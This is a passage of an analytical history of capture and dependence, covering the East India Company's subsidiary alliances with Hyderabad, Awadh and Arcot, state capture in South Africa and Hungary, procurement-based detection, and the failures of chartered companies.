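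Observers may also credit unity for defeats that the captor's own mistakes caused. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that survived an attack from their own elected leaders with similar ones that did not. In the democracies that survived, the leaders had made critical errors, including major policy blunders, that cost them their positions. The leaders who succeeded had mostly avoided such errors or limited the damage.

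Venezuela's opposition learned to cooperate too late. After Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, opposition parties did not coordinate their candidates for the assembly that would write a new constitution, and his alliance easily defeated them. Some of his opponents then tried a military coup and a general strike. In 2005 the parties boycotted the legislative elections, which helped his party gain complete control of the legislature and the Supreme Court. The opposition parties agreed on joint candidates in 2015 and won a supermajority, but the court soon stripped the new legislature of most of its power.

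## Protection treaties and debts that made Indian states dependent

The Nizam of Hyderabad gained land by joining the East India Company's war against Mysore in 1790–92. By 1800 he had given most of it to the Company, along with his right to an independent foreign policy, in return for protection. His treaty was a subsidiary alliance, in which an Indian ruler paid for Company troops to defend him and accepted limits on his dealings with other states. The Company did not have to defeat him to get these terms because he needed protection, and buying it made him less able to manage without the Company's troops.

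Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, made such treaties a deliberate policy. A February 1801 statement of his aims, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Subsidiary alliance*, describes placing Indian states in "such a degree of dependence on the British power" that they could not form a dangerous confederacy.

### The terms at Hyderabad

The Company stayed neutral when the Marathas attacked the Nizam in 1795, and he came to rely on an army led by French officers. In 1798 he agreed to disband that army. In exchange, the Company guaranteed him support against the Marathas and made permanent a British force it already supplied, as Leonard (2013) recounts in *Palmer and Company*. The force now had 6,000 sepoys. The Nizam was to pay 2,417,100 rupees a year towards it, according to Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026).

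A second treaty, signed on 12 October 1800, enlarged the force to 8,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry and stationed it permanently in the Nizam's territory. In a war, all but two battalions would march against the enemy, alongside 15,000 of the Nizam's own soldiers. He could also use the force against rebellious subjects, but only after it was established that they had committed an offence. This condition gave the Company a say in his internal disputes.

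The clauses on diplomacy were stricter. The Nizam promised not to negotiate with any other power without first consulting the Company. He also promised never to attack anyone, and to accept the Company's judgment in any dispute with another state.

The Nizam paid for the troops with land. The treaty gave the Company most of the territory he had gained from Mysore in 1792 and 1799, plus other districts in exchange for the gains he kept. On paper this land yielded more than 6 million rupees a year, though both sides acknowledged that much of it would produce far less. The Company gave up any further claim for the cost of the force, even if the harvests failed. This protected the Nizam from falling into arrears, but he could no longer withhold payment, because after 1800 the Company held both the troops and the land that supported them.

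The treaty left the Nizam absolute at home, declaring that the Company had "no manner of concern" with his relatives, subjects or servants.

### Awadh's growing bill

WordDisk's *Subsidiary alliances* notes that Awadh, Bengal's western neighbour, entered its alliance with the Company in 1765, after its defeat at Buxar. At first its nawab paid for Company troops only when he used them. In 1775 a new treaty with his successor raised the charge for a brigade to 260,000 rupees a month and gave the Company Benares. Lord Cornwallis fixed the payment at 5 million rupees a year in 1787. In 1798 the Company deposed a young nawab it had recognised only months before and enthroned his uncle, Saadat Ali Khan, who agreed to pay 7.6 million.

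The treaty of 1798 also let the Company send extra troops and charge for them. Wellesley sent more troops, raising the bill to about 13 million rupees a year, and pressed Saadat Ali to disband most of his own army. When Saadat Ali protested that he could not afford so many British troops, Wellesley used this as a reason to demand territory. Awadh ceded more than half its land in a treaty of 10 November 1801, which The National Archives lists as a cession "in commutation of Subsidy". The lost districts had yielded about 13.5 million rupees a year.

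Such a settlement can leave a ruler worse off. Suppose a state collects 100 a year, pays 30 for protection and spends 65 on its court, officials and pensions, leaving 5 to spare. If the supplier adds troops costing another 15, the state falls short by 10 every year and builds up arrears. The supplier values land cautiously, so the state has to cede districts yielding 50 to escape payments of 45. It now collects 50 and still spends 65, so its annual shortfall grows to 15. Some spending will end with the lost districts, but the quickest way to save more is to dismiss more of its own soldiers.

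Saadat Ali also promised to govern his remaining territory well and to follow the advice of the Company's officers. Yet the Company's troops now protected him from revolt as well as invasion, so he had less to fear from governing badly. According to Reviews in History's *A Muslim Conspiracy in British India?*, the governor-general, Lord Auckland, negotiated a treaty in 1837 that would have let the British take over Awadh's administration to improve its finances. The Company annexed the whole state in 1856.

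The treaty of 1801 made it much easier for the Company to annex Awadh later, even if the Company's complaints about misgovernment were fair. The alliance had taken half of Awadh's revenue and most of its army, and the nawab's promise to take advice gave the Company a standard by which to condemn his successors. WordDisk nevertheless does not count the annexation as part of the subsidiary system, because the Company justified it on grounds of misgovernment.

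### The Resident at court

The Company kept a representative, called a Resident, at each major Indian court. *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* (2008) describes how a single Resident could control a state through "advice" to its ruler, a system that British officials later copied across much of the empire.

Hyderabad received its first Resident in 1779. Until 1797 the Nizam also kept his own envoy at the Company's headquarters in Calcutta. He then abolished the post because the Resident supposedly represented both governments. After that, his main source of information about the Company's intentions was a Company official.

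Residents also influenced appointments. In 1806 the Resident Thomas Sydenham insisted on the removal of the governor of Berar, a rich northern province of Hyderabad, and the minister Chandu Lal put his brother in charge there. Chandu Lal ran Hyderabad's government from 1809 to 1843, although he was officially only the deputy chief minister for most of that time. Leonard notes that the Company considered the Nizams of this period less important than their ministers, who dealt directly with the Resident.

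A succession gave the Company further leverage, because a new ruler needed recognition. When Sikandar Jah became Nizam in August 1803, he at once confirmed all his father's treaties in writing. In Awadh, Saadat Ali owed his throne to the Company and agreed to pay it more when he became ruler.

Indian ministers and nobles used Residents too. Chandu Lal was on good terms with Henry Russell, Resident from 1811 to 1820, who visited him at home. Russell's successor, Charles Metcalfe, made the minister come to him instead and demanded regular accounts of the state's spending. According to one of Metcalfe's biographers, Chandu Lal responded by playing Metcalfe off against William Palmer, the state's main banker. *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts* finds that Residents depended on Indian elites and administrators who had their own interests, and that royal families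 drew Residents into their feuds. *Empire of Influence* (2023) reports that Residents sometimes misled their own superiors. The Company therefore had less control over these courts than a Resident's personal influence might suggest.

### A second army for Hyderabad

The treaty of 1800 protected the Nizam from arrears on only one force. Chandu Lal later put some of the Nizam's troops in Berar under European officers, who were supposed to reform them. Under successive Residents, these troops, the Hyderabad Contingent, became in practice part of the Company's army. The Nizam had to pay them but could not use them without the Resident's permission, so he raised more soldiers as a counterweight.

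In the late 1810s Chandu Lal borrowed 250,000 rupees a month from Palmer and Company to pay the Contingent. The firm belonged to Palmer, the son of a British general and a noblewoman from Awadh, and to the Gujarati banker Benkati Das. It charged about 24 per cent a year and took the revenues of certain districts as security. At that rate an unpaid debt doubles in a little over three years. Metcalfe considered the lending improper, and most historians have agreed. Leonard, however, argues that the firm charged the normal local rate for a risky loan, and that its critics relied too heavily on the East India Company's records.

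The firm's claims reached about 10 million rupees. The governor-general, Lord Hastings, sent that sum to Hyderabad to settle them, and in return the Nizam permanently gave up 700,000 rupees a year that the Company owed him for some coastal districts. Interest on the debt would have cost him about 2.4 million a year, so the exchange itself was a good bargain for him. But he still had to pay the Contingent. Palmer's firm failed in 1824, other bankers took its place, and by about 1845 the Resident was paying the troops himself, which made the Company the Nizam's creditor. In 1853 the Company forced him to give up Berar.

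Hyderabad supported the British during the rebellion of 1857. The British later cancelled a debt of 5 million rupees and returned some districts, as *A Collection of Treaties Engagements and Sanads Relating to India* records, but they kept Berar.

### The creditors of Arcot

Muhammad Ali, the nawab of Arcot, ruled the Carnatic, the region around Madras. In the mid-1760s he agreed to pay for a joint army under East India Company officers. *Nawabi Karnatak* (Wibulsilp, 2019) reports that the Company's directors told their officials in Madras to hide from the soldiers that he was paying them. The nawab complained, "Surely they are mine as I pay them," when the governor of Madras refused in 1771 to let him send these troops against his rival, the raja of Tanjore.

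The nawab kept trying, and his secretary recorded that he won the governor over that summer by promising him 100,000 pagodas (about £40,000), outbidding the raja, who reportedly paid 30,000 a year. The campaign ended in a compromise, but a second one took Tanjore in 1773. The nawab also began to build his own army. He hired British officers by offering better pay and rank than the Company did, bought weapons through other European ports and set up foundries. He planned twelve battalions of infantry and 6,000 cavalry.

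More than 150 Britons in Madras, many of them Company employees, had lent the nawab money in return for a share of Tanjore's taxes. The Company's directors then ordered that Tanjore be returned to its raja. When Governor Lord Pigot carried out the order in 1776, most of his council joined in overthrowing him, and he died in captivity, but the creditors did not get Tanjore back. In 1777 the nawab owed his mutinous soldiers 700,000 pagodas. To pay part of this, he borrowed another 400,000 from British lenders, who required him to disband 9,000 infantry.

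In 1781, during another war with Mysore, the nawab assigned all the Carnatic's revenue to the Company for five years, keeping a sixth for himself. Lord Macartney, the governor of Madras who had made this agreement, then used the nawab's shortage of money to press him to disband most of his remaining troops.

By then the private debts had become a political issue in London, and Pitt's India Act of 1784 required the directors to investigate them. *The Relations between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* (Chandra, 1932) reports that the directors drafted orders for Madras to examine every claim. The Board of Control, a new government body that supervised the Company, struck out most of the inquiry and accepted nearly all the claims. The nawab was to pay 1.2 million pagodas a year, and by the directors' reckoning more than half would go to private creditors. The directors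 objected that no more than a sixth of the private claims was above suspicion. The nawab had given out some of the bonds as presents or bribes, not in return for loans. The directors' lawyer nevertheless told them that they had to obey the Board.

The Board argued that some people had bought the bonds in good faith, that debtor and creditors both accepted the debts, and that an inquiry would cause delay and probably discover little. The nawab's acceptance was weak evidence that the debts were valid, since he wanted the creditors as allies. Paul Benfield, one of the largest creditors, sat in Parliament with several associates. Chandra concludes that the Board did not want to offend them, though he thinks a corrupt bargain unlikely. If he is right, creditors with a claim on the Carnatic's taxes had gained influence over the body that decided whether their claim was valid.

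Wibulsilp argues that until the late 1770s the nawab's debts, which historians have often blamed for his submission to the Company, helped him more than they hurt him, because they gave influential Britons a reason to support his plans. The conquest of Tanjore fits this view. But the debts helped him only while he could promise new revenue, and after 1776 he had little left to promise. A treaty of 1787 required him to pay 900,000 pagodas a year for defence on top of the 1.2 million for his debts, and let the Company take over certain districts if he failed to pay.

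The nawab of the Carnatic still exploited the terms of his treaty. It entitled him to Company troops to enforce his authority, and in 1789–90 he demanded them against two local chiefs. Officials in London complained that he was using their soldiers as mercenaries. In 1792 the Company took over collecting tribute from many such chiefs, and in 1801 it annexed the Carnatic.

### Why leaving became harder

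Dependence grows when a purchased service replaces the buyer's own capacity and that capacity becomes more expensive to rebuild each year. Suppose a ruler's army costs 8 a year, and he disbands it because the Company offers the same protection for 7. Rebuilding the army would cost 10, so defending himself for the next ten years would cost 90, or 9 a year, and the Company can charge almost 9 before he would save money by leaving. A decade later his officers have retired or changed employer and rebuilding would cost 30, so by the same calculation the Company can charge almost 11.

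The price of a long contract for troops cannot rise far if the ruler keeps enough officers and weapons to rebuild his own army cheaply, or can hire troops from someone else. Indian rulers often had neither safeguard. Their supplier was also a conqueror with troops already in the country, so a ruler who tried to end the contract might have to fight the army he was paying for.

Debt makes an alliance even harder to leave, because a lender can demand repayment when the borrower looks for another ally. But debt can also help a ruler, as the nawab of Arcot understood, because creditors who expect to lose their money if he falls have a reason to keep him in power.

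### What rulers gained, and how they might have kept a way out

The Nizam did get security for his money. *The Marquess Wellesley K.G. in India 1798-1805* describes the treaty of 1800 as necessary for him because the Marathas were stirring up revolt among his subjects and the existing force was too small to stop an invasion. In 1803–04 his troops fought alongside the Company's to defeat Maratha armies, and he recovered most of Berar. In 1822 the Company released him from the Marathas' old claim to part of his revenue. His family ruled Hyderabad until 1948, whereas Tipu Sultan of Mysore, who refused such an alliance, lost his kingdom and was killed in 1799.

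This is a good argument for the Nizam's choice but a weaker one for the system, because the Company's own army killed Tipu, and rulers were partly paying the Company for safety from the Company itself. The benefits also went mainly to the ruling dynasties, while taxpayers in Berar and the Carnatic paid soldiers and creditors they had not chosen.

A weak ruler could still have bought protection on less dangerous terms. Paying in cash for a fixed period would have let him stop paying, which the Nizam could not do after ceding land permanently. A limit on the number of troops would have spared Awadh the increase that led to the cession of 1801. It would have had to cover every force the ruler paid for, since Hyderabad's later debts came from the Contingent. An envoy in Calcutta would have given the Nizam a source of information besides the Resident.

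Keeping an army and a second supplier would have helped most, but both were expensive. The nawab of Arcot tried this and ran out of money when he lost Tanjore. Several rulers instead sent missions to Britain to bypass the Company's men in India and appeal to their superiors. *Indian Political Representations in Britain during the Transition to Colonialism* (Fisher, 2004) finds that these missions worked in relative isolation and never developed a common policy. They also had to appeal to authorities in the Company's own country, where some of the nawab's creditors sat in Parliament.

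## How accountability bodies are taken over

A captor's gains are safest when the people who should examine them depend on the captor or fear it. When the East India Company's directors doubted the nawab of Arcot's debts, for example, a government board had the final say, and it did not want to offend creditors with seats in Parliament. Modern states give the work of examination to accountability bodies such as courts, prosecutors and auditors, so a captor that already controls ministries and contracts has a strong reason to take over these bodies too.

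### Three channels of capture

Dávid-Barrett divides state capture into three channels. Captors can shape the rules, for example by rewriting the constitution or the law on party donations. They can steer administrative decisions, usually by choosing the officials who award contracts, budgets and jobs. They can also disable accountability bodies. The first two channels roughly match what Hellman and Kaufmann called state capture and administrative corruption.

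Control of a prosecutor or an auditor may bring in little money, but it protects money gained in other ways. Suppose a rigged contract is worth 10 to an official and a conviction would cost him 40. If the chance of conviction is 30 per cent, the contract loses him 2 on average, so he leaves it alone. If a friendly chief prosecutor reduces the chance to 5 per cent, the same contract gains him 8 on average. The prosecutor also protects him from conviction for contracts he rigged years ago, but only while the prosecutor holds the post. An official who has committed many crimes therefore has much more to lose from an election than an honest one. Dávid-Barrett sees this need for impunity as one reason why such leaders cling to power.

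Captors can usually weaken or control a watchdog without abolishing it. They can cut an auditor's budget, hold back its reports, or fill a post only on an "acting" basis, so that the holder must keep pleasing them to stay in it. In *State Capture and Inequality* (2021), Dávid-Barrett compares these methods to modules, which captors can use separately or combine. Captors become harder to dislodge as they gain control of more areas.

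### South Africa: ministers, boards and contracts

The Zondo Commission was the public inquiry into state capture in South Africa under Jacob Zuma, who was president from May 2009 to February 2018. It heard more than 300 witnesses over 429 days. According to *The Zondo Commission* (2022), a summary by the South African research institute PARI, the inquiry found that a small group and its collaborators had conspired to redirect state resources to themselves, largely through appointments, dismissals and changes to how public bodies buy things.

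Cabinet posts mattered because ministers choose who runs the state companies. *Varieties of state capture* (Ismail, 2025) lists Zuma's most disputed choices as Mosebenzi Zwane for mineral resources and Malusi Gigaba and Des van Rooyen for finance. Ministers loyal to Zuma put other allies in charge of these companies. Brian Molefe ran Transnet, the rail company, and later Eskom, the electricity company, while Dudu Myeni chaired South African Airways. The Zondo Commission found both complicit in state capture.

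Friendly managers could then change how the companies awarded contracts. The commission found a similar pattern at one company after another. Managers gave a few people control of purchasing decisions, bypassed the usual checks and sidelined employees who objected. Winning contractors paid kickbacks to the network around the Gupta brothers, or took on a Gupta-linked firm as a subcontractor. Prices rose as each participant tried to take a larger share.

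The commission estimated that capture had tainted about 57 billion rand (R57 billion) of public spending, of which R41.2 billion came from Transnet and R14.8 billion from Eskom. At least R15 billion reached the Guptas, or R15.5 billion according to the Mail & Guardian's *R57-billion* (2022). The R57 billion is what the state spent on tainted contracts, some of which delivered something, so it does not measure the loss. Ismail repeats an estimate that the Guptas acquired about $26 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's figure for all the tainted spending because it is several times larger.

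Transnet and Eskom account for more than 97 per cent of the total, which suggests that a captor can extract a great deal from a state by controlling the management of two companies. But the figure also depends on where the commission looked. Justice Zondo wrote that investigating every municipality, department and state company, as his terms of reference required, would have taken more than ten years. His inquiry found other networks, including one around the contractor Bosasa, with Zuma as the main link between them.

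The Guptas also owned a television channel and a newspaper, which took government advertising and spread disinformation. Zuma's party protected him in parliament, where he survived six motions of no confidence. With this support, he had more to fear from investigators than from voters or legislators.

### The revenue service

A tax authority can compare what people declare with what they spend, and Dávid-Barrett thinks this is why Zuma's circle needed to disarm the South African Revenue Service (SARS). In September 2014 Zuma made Tom Moyane its commissioner. The *Final report of the Nugent Inquiry into Tax Administration and Governance* (2018) describes what followed as a "premeditated offensive" by Moyane and the South African office of Bain & Company, an American consultancy. In the inquiry's view, Moyane wanted control of SARS and Bain wanted fees.

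Bain began planning long before Moyane became commissioner of SARS. Vittorio Massone, who headed Bain's local office, first met him in October 2013. By then, Bain had used public information alone to prepare 26 slides on transforming SARS. In April 2014, after a meeting with Zuma, Massone told a colleague that the SARS project would go ahead right after the elections. In June, Bain presented Moyane with a plan for his first 100 days. In one slide, Bain advised him to identify people who might hamper change and marked some of them "to neutralise".

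Moyane's appointment allowed them to carry out the plan. The chief operating officer, whom Bain's slides had singled out for testing, resigned within weeks. SARS then invited five firms to bid for a review of the organisation and gave them a week to respond. It chose Bain, which had bid R2.38 million, half its usual rates. Officials had told the committee approving the contract that SARS would seek new bids for any later work. But SARS gave Bain the restructuring work without competitive bidding, for about R164 million, almost 70 times the price of the review. Bain has since repaid its fees with interest.

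The restructuring removed many of the people who might have objected to further changes. Control of all taxpayers' affairs passed to Jonas Makwakwa, who had attended one of the planning meetings. SARS broke up its Large Business Centre, which had handled all of each big company's taxes in one place. It also dispersed its anti-corruption unit, which a 2010 government audit had ranked the best of those in 85 departments. The unit's investigators ended up checking forged medical notes. A new team that reported to Moyane was supposed to investigate the illegal tobacco trade, but instead investigated the officials who had previously worked on it. Moyane also used allegations about a "rogue unit" to force out senior managers. Both the Nugent and Zondo commissions concluded that no such unit had existed.

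Control of SARS also gave Moyane money and legal standing to use against critics outside it. In SARS's name, he sued a newspaper, its journalists, a former SARS spokesman and an author. In October 2017 SARS asked a court to order the Auditor-General to give it a clean audit. The Nugent Commission knew of no precedent for such a suit. The dispute was over bonuses for senior managers, so Moyane probably brought the case for their benefit rather than Zuma's. Even so, the case shows how the head of a captured body can use it to attack one that is still independent. The commission found that Moyane "dismantled the elements of governance one by one" (quoted in Fin24, 2018).

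The damage appears in the gap between what SARS collected and what the budget had forecast at the start of each year.

| Tax year | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2014/15 | R7.3 billion |
| 2015/16 | R11.3 billion |
| 2016/17 | R30.7 billion |
| 2017/18 | about R49 billion |

These add up to R98 billion, which is close to the R100 billion shortfall reported in BusinessLIVE's *Sars commissioner should be apolitical, says Nugent* (2018). Overoptimistic forecasts and the weak economy could account for some of it. Cecil Morden, a retired Treasury official who analysed the figures for the Nugent Commission, thought the economy explained only part of the shortfall and inefficiency at SARS explained the rest. The commission agreed but accepted that it could not establish the causes with certainty.

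Two details support Morden. Customs duties and the excise on goods such as alcohol and tobacco fell furthest short of what SARS normally collected from them, and SARS had disbanded the units that investigated smuggling. Tax revenue had been growing 1.2 times as fast as the economy before 2016, but then grew only at the same rate. If the economy grows by 6 per cent before adjusting for inflation, that change reduces revenue growth from 7.2 to 6 per cent, or by R12 billion a year on revenue of R1 trillion.

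The evidence that Moyane's SARS served the Guptas directly is weaker. After the major banks closed the Guptas' accounts in 2016, SARS paid tax refunds for several of their companies into a lawyer's trust account, which the law did not allow. The commission looked for improper influence behind these payments and found only administrative failure. It made no finding on another refund, to a Gupta company called Oakbay, because a disciplinary case was pending.

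### Prosecutors, the Public Protector and the attempts that failed

The weakening of law enforcement began before Zuma became president. In 2008 parliament voted to disband the Scorpions, an elite investigative unit, after his supporters accused his predecessor, Thabo Mbeki, of using it against political enemies. Prosecutors dropped corruption charges against Zuma weeks before his inauguration. As president, he chose Menzi Simelane and then Shaun Abrahams to head the national prosecuting authority.

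Ismail concludes that these appointments helped to shield Zuma and his allies. If so, they gave the network time, because managers could keep signing contracts with little fear of trial. Ismail's claim is less certain than the findings about Transnet and SARS, because Justice Zondo chose not to make findings about the law enforcement agencies. The Constitutional Court also annulled Simelane's appointment in 2012.

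A new Public Protector took office too late to save Zuma. Thuli Madonsela published her report on state capture in October 2016, as her term was ending. She recommended a commission of inquiry led by a judge whom the chief justice would select, which kept Zuma from choosing his own investigator. Zuma challenged this in court and lost. Busisiwe Mkhwebane, whom Zuma appointed to succeed Madonsela, also helped to shield him, according to Ismail, but she could not withdraw a report that was already public.

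Other attempts failed outright. Zuma's government wanted Rosatom, a Russian state company, to build nuclear power plants at a greatly inflated price, and some people speculated that a uranium mine owned by the Guptas would supply the fuel. Two non-governmental organisations, Earthlife Africa and the Southern African Faith Communities' Environment Institute, sued. In April 2017 the Western Cape High Court ruled the government's arrangements unlawful, partly because officials had skipped public consultation. Ismail also credits journalists and civil society with stopping the looting of the Public Investment Corporation, which manages more than R1 trillion in public workers' pension savings.

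The Treasury also narrowly escaped capture. In December 2015 Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, and replaced him with van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament. The rand fell sharply, and within days Zuma replaced van Rooyen with the more trusted Pravin Gordhan. Nene later told the Zondo Commission he believed he had been dismissed for resisting certain projects, including the nuclear deal. According to The Presidency's *Part Four of the State Capture Commission Report received* (2022), the commission titled this part of its report the "attempted capture" of the Treasury. Zuma removed Gordhan in 2017, but by then the courts, the press and the currency markets had made his plans slower and more expensive to carry out.

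### Hungary: capture by statute

Viktor Orbán could do openly in parliament much of what Zuma's allies had to arrange in private. In April 2010 his party Fidesz and a small ally won about 53 per cent of the list vote and 263 of 386 seats, more than the two thirds they needed to amend the constitution on their own. South Africa's ruling party had won 264 of 400 seats a year earlier, three short of two thirds.

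Within months of winning its parliamentary majority, Fidesz used it against the constitutional court. When the court struck down a retroactive tax of 98 per cent on some severance payments, parliament took away its power to review most tax and budget laws. Parliament also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and let the governing majority nominate candidates alone. A new constitution, passed without opposition votes, took effect in January 2012. The government lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against this in November 2012, after the government had been able to fill many of the posts.

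With a weaker court to restrain it, parliament rewrote the electoral rules. It reduced itself to 199 seats, 106 of them for single-member constituencies decided in one round. Votes for losing constituency candidates already counted toward their parties' national lists, and the new law added the winner's surplus votes. If a Fidesz candidate beat a rival by 20,000 votes to 12,000, the rival's list still received 12,000 votes, but Fidesz now gained 7,999 list votes as well as the seat.

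In 2014 Fidesz won 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority, with about 45 per cent of the list vote. The new rules only partly explain this result, because constituency systems usually favour the largest party, the opposition was divided, and the old rules had already turned 53 per cent of the vote into 68 per cent of the seats. But with one seat fewer, Fidesz would have lacked the power to change the constitution alone, so even a small advantage from the new rules mattered. Fidesz lost that power in a by-election in 2015 and regained it in 2018. The bonus for winners would also help any rival that overtook Fidesz.

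Fidesz also gained control of the media partly through law. From 2010, a media council supervised broadcasting, and the governing majority chose all its members for nine-year terms. In 2018, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation. The government exempted the merger from review by the competition authority by declaring it to be of national strategic importance. These arrangements were still largely in place when Fidesz went into the April 2026 election after sixteen years in office.

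Hungary is harder to judge than South Africa. Nugent could show that Moyane had misled a minister and that SARS had broken procurement rules, but Orbán's government had written many of the rules an investigator would have to apply to it.

### Reading capture from public contracts

Public procurement takes about 30 per cent of government spending in rich countries, and it leaves records even where no witness will talk. In *From Corruption to State Capture* (2016), Mihály Fazekas and István János Tóth used such records to study capture in Hungary. They looked for contracts with warning signs, such as a single bidder or very little time to bid, then examined where those contracts clustered in the network of public buyers and private suppliers.

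Suppose ten public bodies sign ten contracts each, and ten of the hundred look suspicious. If each body signed one of them, the country may have a few dishonest officials scattered across government. If one ministry signed all ten, and they went to three linked firms, someone has probably captured that ministry. The rate of suspicious contracts is the same in both cases, so a measure of average corruption would not distinguish them. Dávid-Barrett's 2021 paper describes captors who "cluster around parts of the state" from which they can best extract money and exert power.

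The method can also help distinguish political favouritism from ordinary corruption. If the suspicious contracts move to different firms soon after a change of government, the winners probably depended on their political connections. The warning signs would have flagged Bain's work at SARS, because the tender for the cheap first contract lasted a week and the expensive second contract was awarded without competition.

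However, a single bidder may just be the only firm that makes a specialised machine, so the results indicate risk but don't prove guilt. The measure also works less well once a captor changes the law. If parliament exempts a category of contracts from competitive tendering, there may be no tenders left to examine, and capture can seem to decline even though it has grown.

### Why some capture is easier to see

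Ismail attributes differences in how visible capture is to the strength of a country's institutions and its level of democracy. Where officials follow written rules, captors have to change the rules or replace the officials, which leaves behind appointment letters, tenders, legal opinions and consultants' slides. Captors can ignore rules that exist mainly on paper and make private deals. Democracy affects whether journalists can publish what they find and whether citizens can act on it.

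Ismail classes Malaysia as having strong institutions but less democracy. In 2009, Prime Minister Najib Razak set up a state investment fund there called 1MDB, and he ran the finance ministry himself. His circle exempted the fund from money-laundering controls that applied to similar funds, which left a formal change for investigators to find. The government made the auditor's report on 1MDB an official secret and suspended two news outlets, but the scandal still came out through leaked emails, which foreign newspapers could also publish. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, four separate networks informally tax small-scale gold miners around the town of Kamituga. Outsiders can see who collects the money, but it is much harder for them to find out who shares it.

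Strong institutions can also change how captors seek influence. Ismail cites researchers who argue that anti-corruption reforms in South Korea pushed Samsung away from bribery and towards influencing the laws on inheritance, tax and company control that help its founding family keep the firm.

Ismail's own figures fit the argument only loosely. South Africa, her main example of strong institutions, ranks at the 41st percentile for government effectiveness in the World Bank data for 2023, level with Sri Lanka and just below Benin. The data come from after Zuma's presidency, so capture may have caused part of the weakness. Ismail treats such rankings as rough guides and relies more on case studies, but researchers can study only the capture that someone has noticed. If capture in weak states usually stays hidden, case studies will overrepresent places where it is visible.

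Capture can be hard to stop even when it is visible. In Hungary, Orbán's constitution and electoral law were public. Visibility helped South Africans because courts that Zuma did not control could act on what journalists and the Public Protector had exposed, and because he could not legally rewrite the constitution on his own.

### Is there a standard order?

Ismail suggests that capture may often begin with money and move on to elections, courts and the media once corruption has made the captors unpopular and afraid of prosecution. Malaysia fits this pattern well. Najib's circle took money from 1MDB for years, and after the leaks of 2015 he purged critics and suppressed reports.

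Hungary does not fit, because Fidesz changed the constitutional court's powers in its first year and the electoral law in its second, long before the media merger of 2018. Ismail suggests that Orbán may have weakened democracy to avoid being held accountable for corruption. That might explain his motive, but it would not mean that the money came first. In Sri Lanka, President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's government also used a two-thirds majority early. Less than a year after his election in 2019, it stripped the anti-corruption agency of its power to start investigations.

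South Africa only partly fits Ismail's sequence. The large contracts came before Moyane's takeover of SARS, as the sequence implies, but parliament had voted to disband the Scorpions before Zuma became president. Zuma still faced old corruption allegations when he took office, so he needed protection from the start.

Dávid-Barrett expects the order to vary. She thinks captors in more democratic countries may have to weaken accountability bodies before they can change the constitution, while captors in authoritarian states face fewer checks from the start. Her 2021 paper gives Boris Johnson's government in Britain as an example of targeting accountability bodies first, citing its attacks on judges and its plan to end the Electoral Commission's power to prosecute. Johnson's own party forced him out in 2022, so his case is better evidence of what a leader may try first than of how capture proceeds.

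The order of capture in these cases depended on what the captors already controlled and what they feared. Orbán had the votes to change the constitution and used them at once. Zuma feared an old prosecution, so his allies dealt with the investigators early. Najib controlled a fund that few people were watching, so he had less need to silence critics until they learned what he had done.

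## How chartered companies stalled, failed or were absorbed by states

Unlike the East India Company in Bengal, most chartered companies never governed anything larger than a few forts, and many went bankrupt. In *Outsourcing Empire*, a review in the London Review of Books, the historian Linda Colley quotes Phillips and Sharman's description of their own book as "a comparative study of the failure of company-states". She thinks the book stresses the companies' worldwide importance while carefully documenting how puny and short-lived many of them were.

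### How few companies came to rule

In an early count, the French writer André Morellet, who opposed his country's East India monopoly, listed 55 joint-stock companies for foreign trade founded in various parts of Europe since 1600. He held that all of them had failed through mismanagement despite their exclusive privileges. Adam Smith repeated the figure in *The Wealth of Nations* but thought Morellet had wrongly included two or three companies and left out several others.

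A base rate has to count the survivors as well as the failures. Adding the English and Dutch East India Companies and the Hudson's Bay Company to the list of failures brings the total to about 58. Two of these, or 3 per cent, came to rule large populations. The proportion rises to 7 per cent if it includes the Hudson's Bay Company, whose vast territory had few inhabitants, and the Dutch West India Company, which held half of Brazil for about twenty years. These percentages are rough, and they probably understate the chances of a company that was trying to gain territory, because the total includes companies such as the South Sea Company, which never had a fort.

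Far more companies held large territories in the late nineteenth century, because European governments chartered them to administer land that the governments wanted to claim cheaply. Phillips and Sharman find that these companies either failed within a few years or survived at a loss. The German New Guinea Company lasted from 1885 to 1899. According to Blumlo's (2022) review of *Outsourcing Empire*, governments controlled the new companies closely, especially in matters of war. These companies started with large territories, so they provide little evidence about whether small gains lead to large ones.

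### A stronger opponent

In the 1680s the East India Company tried to take by force what it had previously requested as a favour. Its leading figure in London, the financier Sir Josiah Child, adopted what History Today calls a deliberate policy of armed force. After disputes with Mughal officials over customs duties, the Company sent ships and soldiers to Bengal in 1686 and planned to seize the port of Chittagong. Its men fought at Hugli and withdrew down the river, and many died of fever. A second fleet reached Chittagong in early 1689, but its commander judged the port too strong to take and sailed to Madras.

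On the west coast, the Company seized Mughal merchant ships, and the Mughals attacked Bombay in response. Epoch Magazine puts the besieging army at 14,000 men. According to Historic UK's *Josiah Child's War*, the siege and blockade lasted almost a year, and hunger forced the English to seek terms. The Company sent envoys to apologise, promised to behave better and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees. Farooqui judges in *When Mughals stopped East India Company's Chittagong invasion, siege on Bombay* that the Company might have lost the town forever.

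The fine was worth nearly £19,000, about an eighth of what the Company had been investing in Bengal each year. The emperor Aurangzeb had good reasons to be lenient. He was occupied with wars in southern India, English trade brought his empire silver, and English ships could still harass Muslim pilgrims on their way to Mecca. His victory ended the Company's attempts at conquest for more than fifty years, but the Company stayed in Bengal, where it founded Calcutta in 1690. By the time it fought in Bengal again, the Mughal empire had broken up.

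Other opponents expelled companies. The Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong (Koxinga) drove the Dutch East India Company out of Taiwan in 1662, as Clulow and Mostert recount. In 1727 the West African kingdom of Dahomey forced the Royal African Company out of its fort at Whydah. The Company of Scotland, founded in 1695, tried to settle in Panama and lost some of its people to Spanish soldiers.

### The loss of protection at home

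The Royal African Company was an English slave-trading company that depended heavily on royal favour. Charles II chartered it in 1672 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with West Africa. It could seize the ships and goods of interlopers (merchants who broke the monopoly) and try their cases in its own courts, whose rulings could not be appealed.

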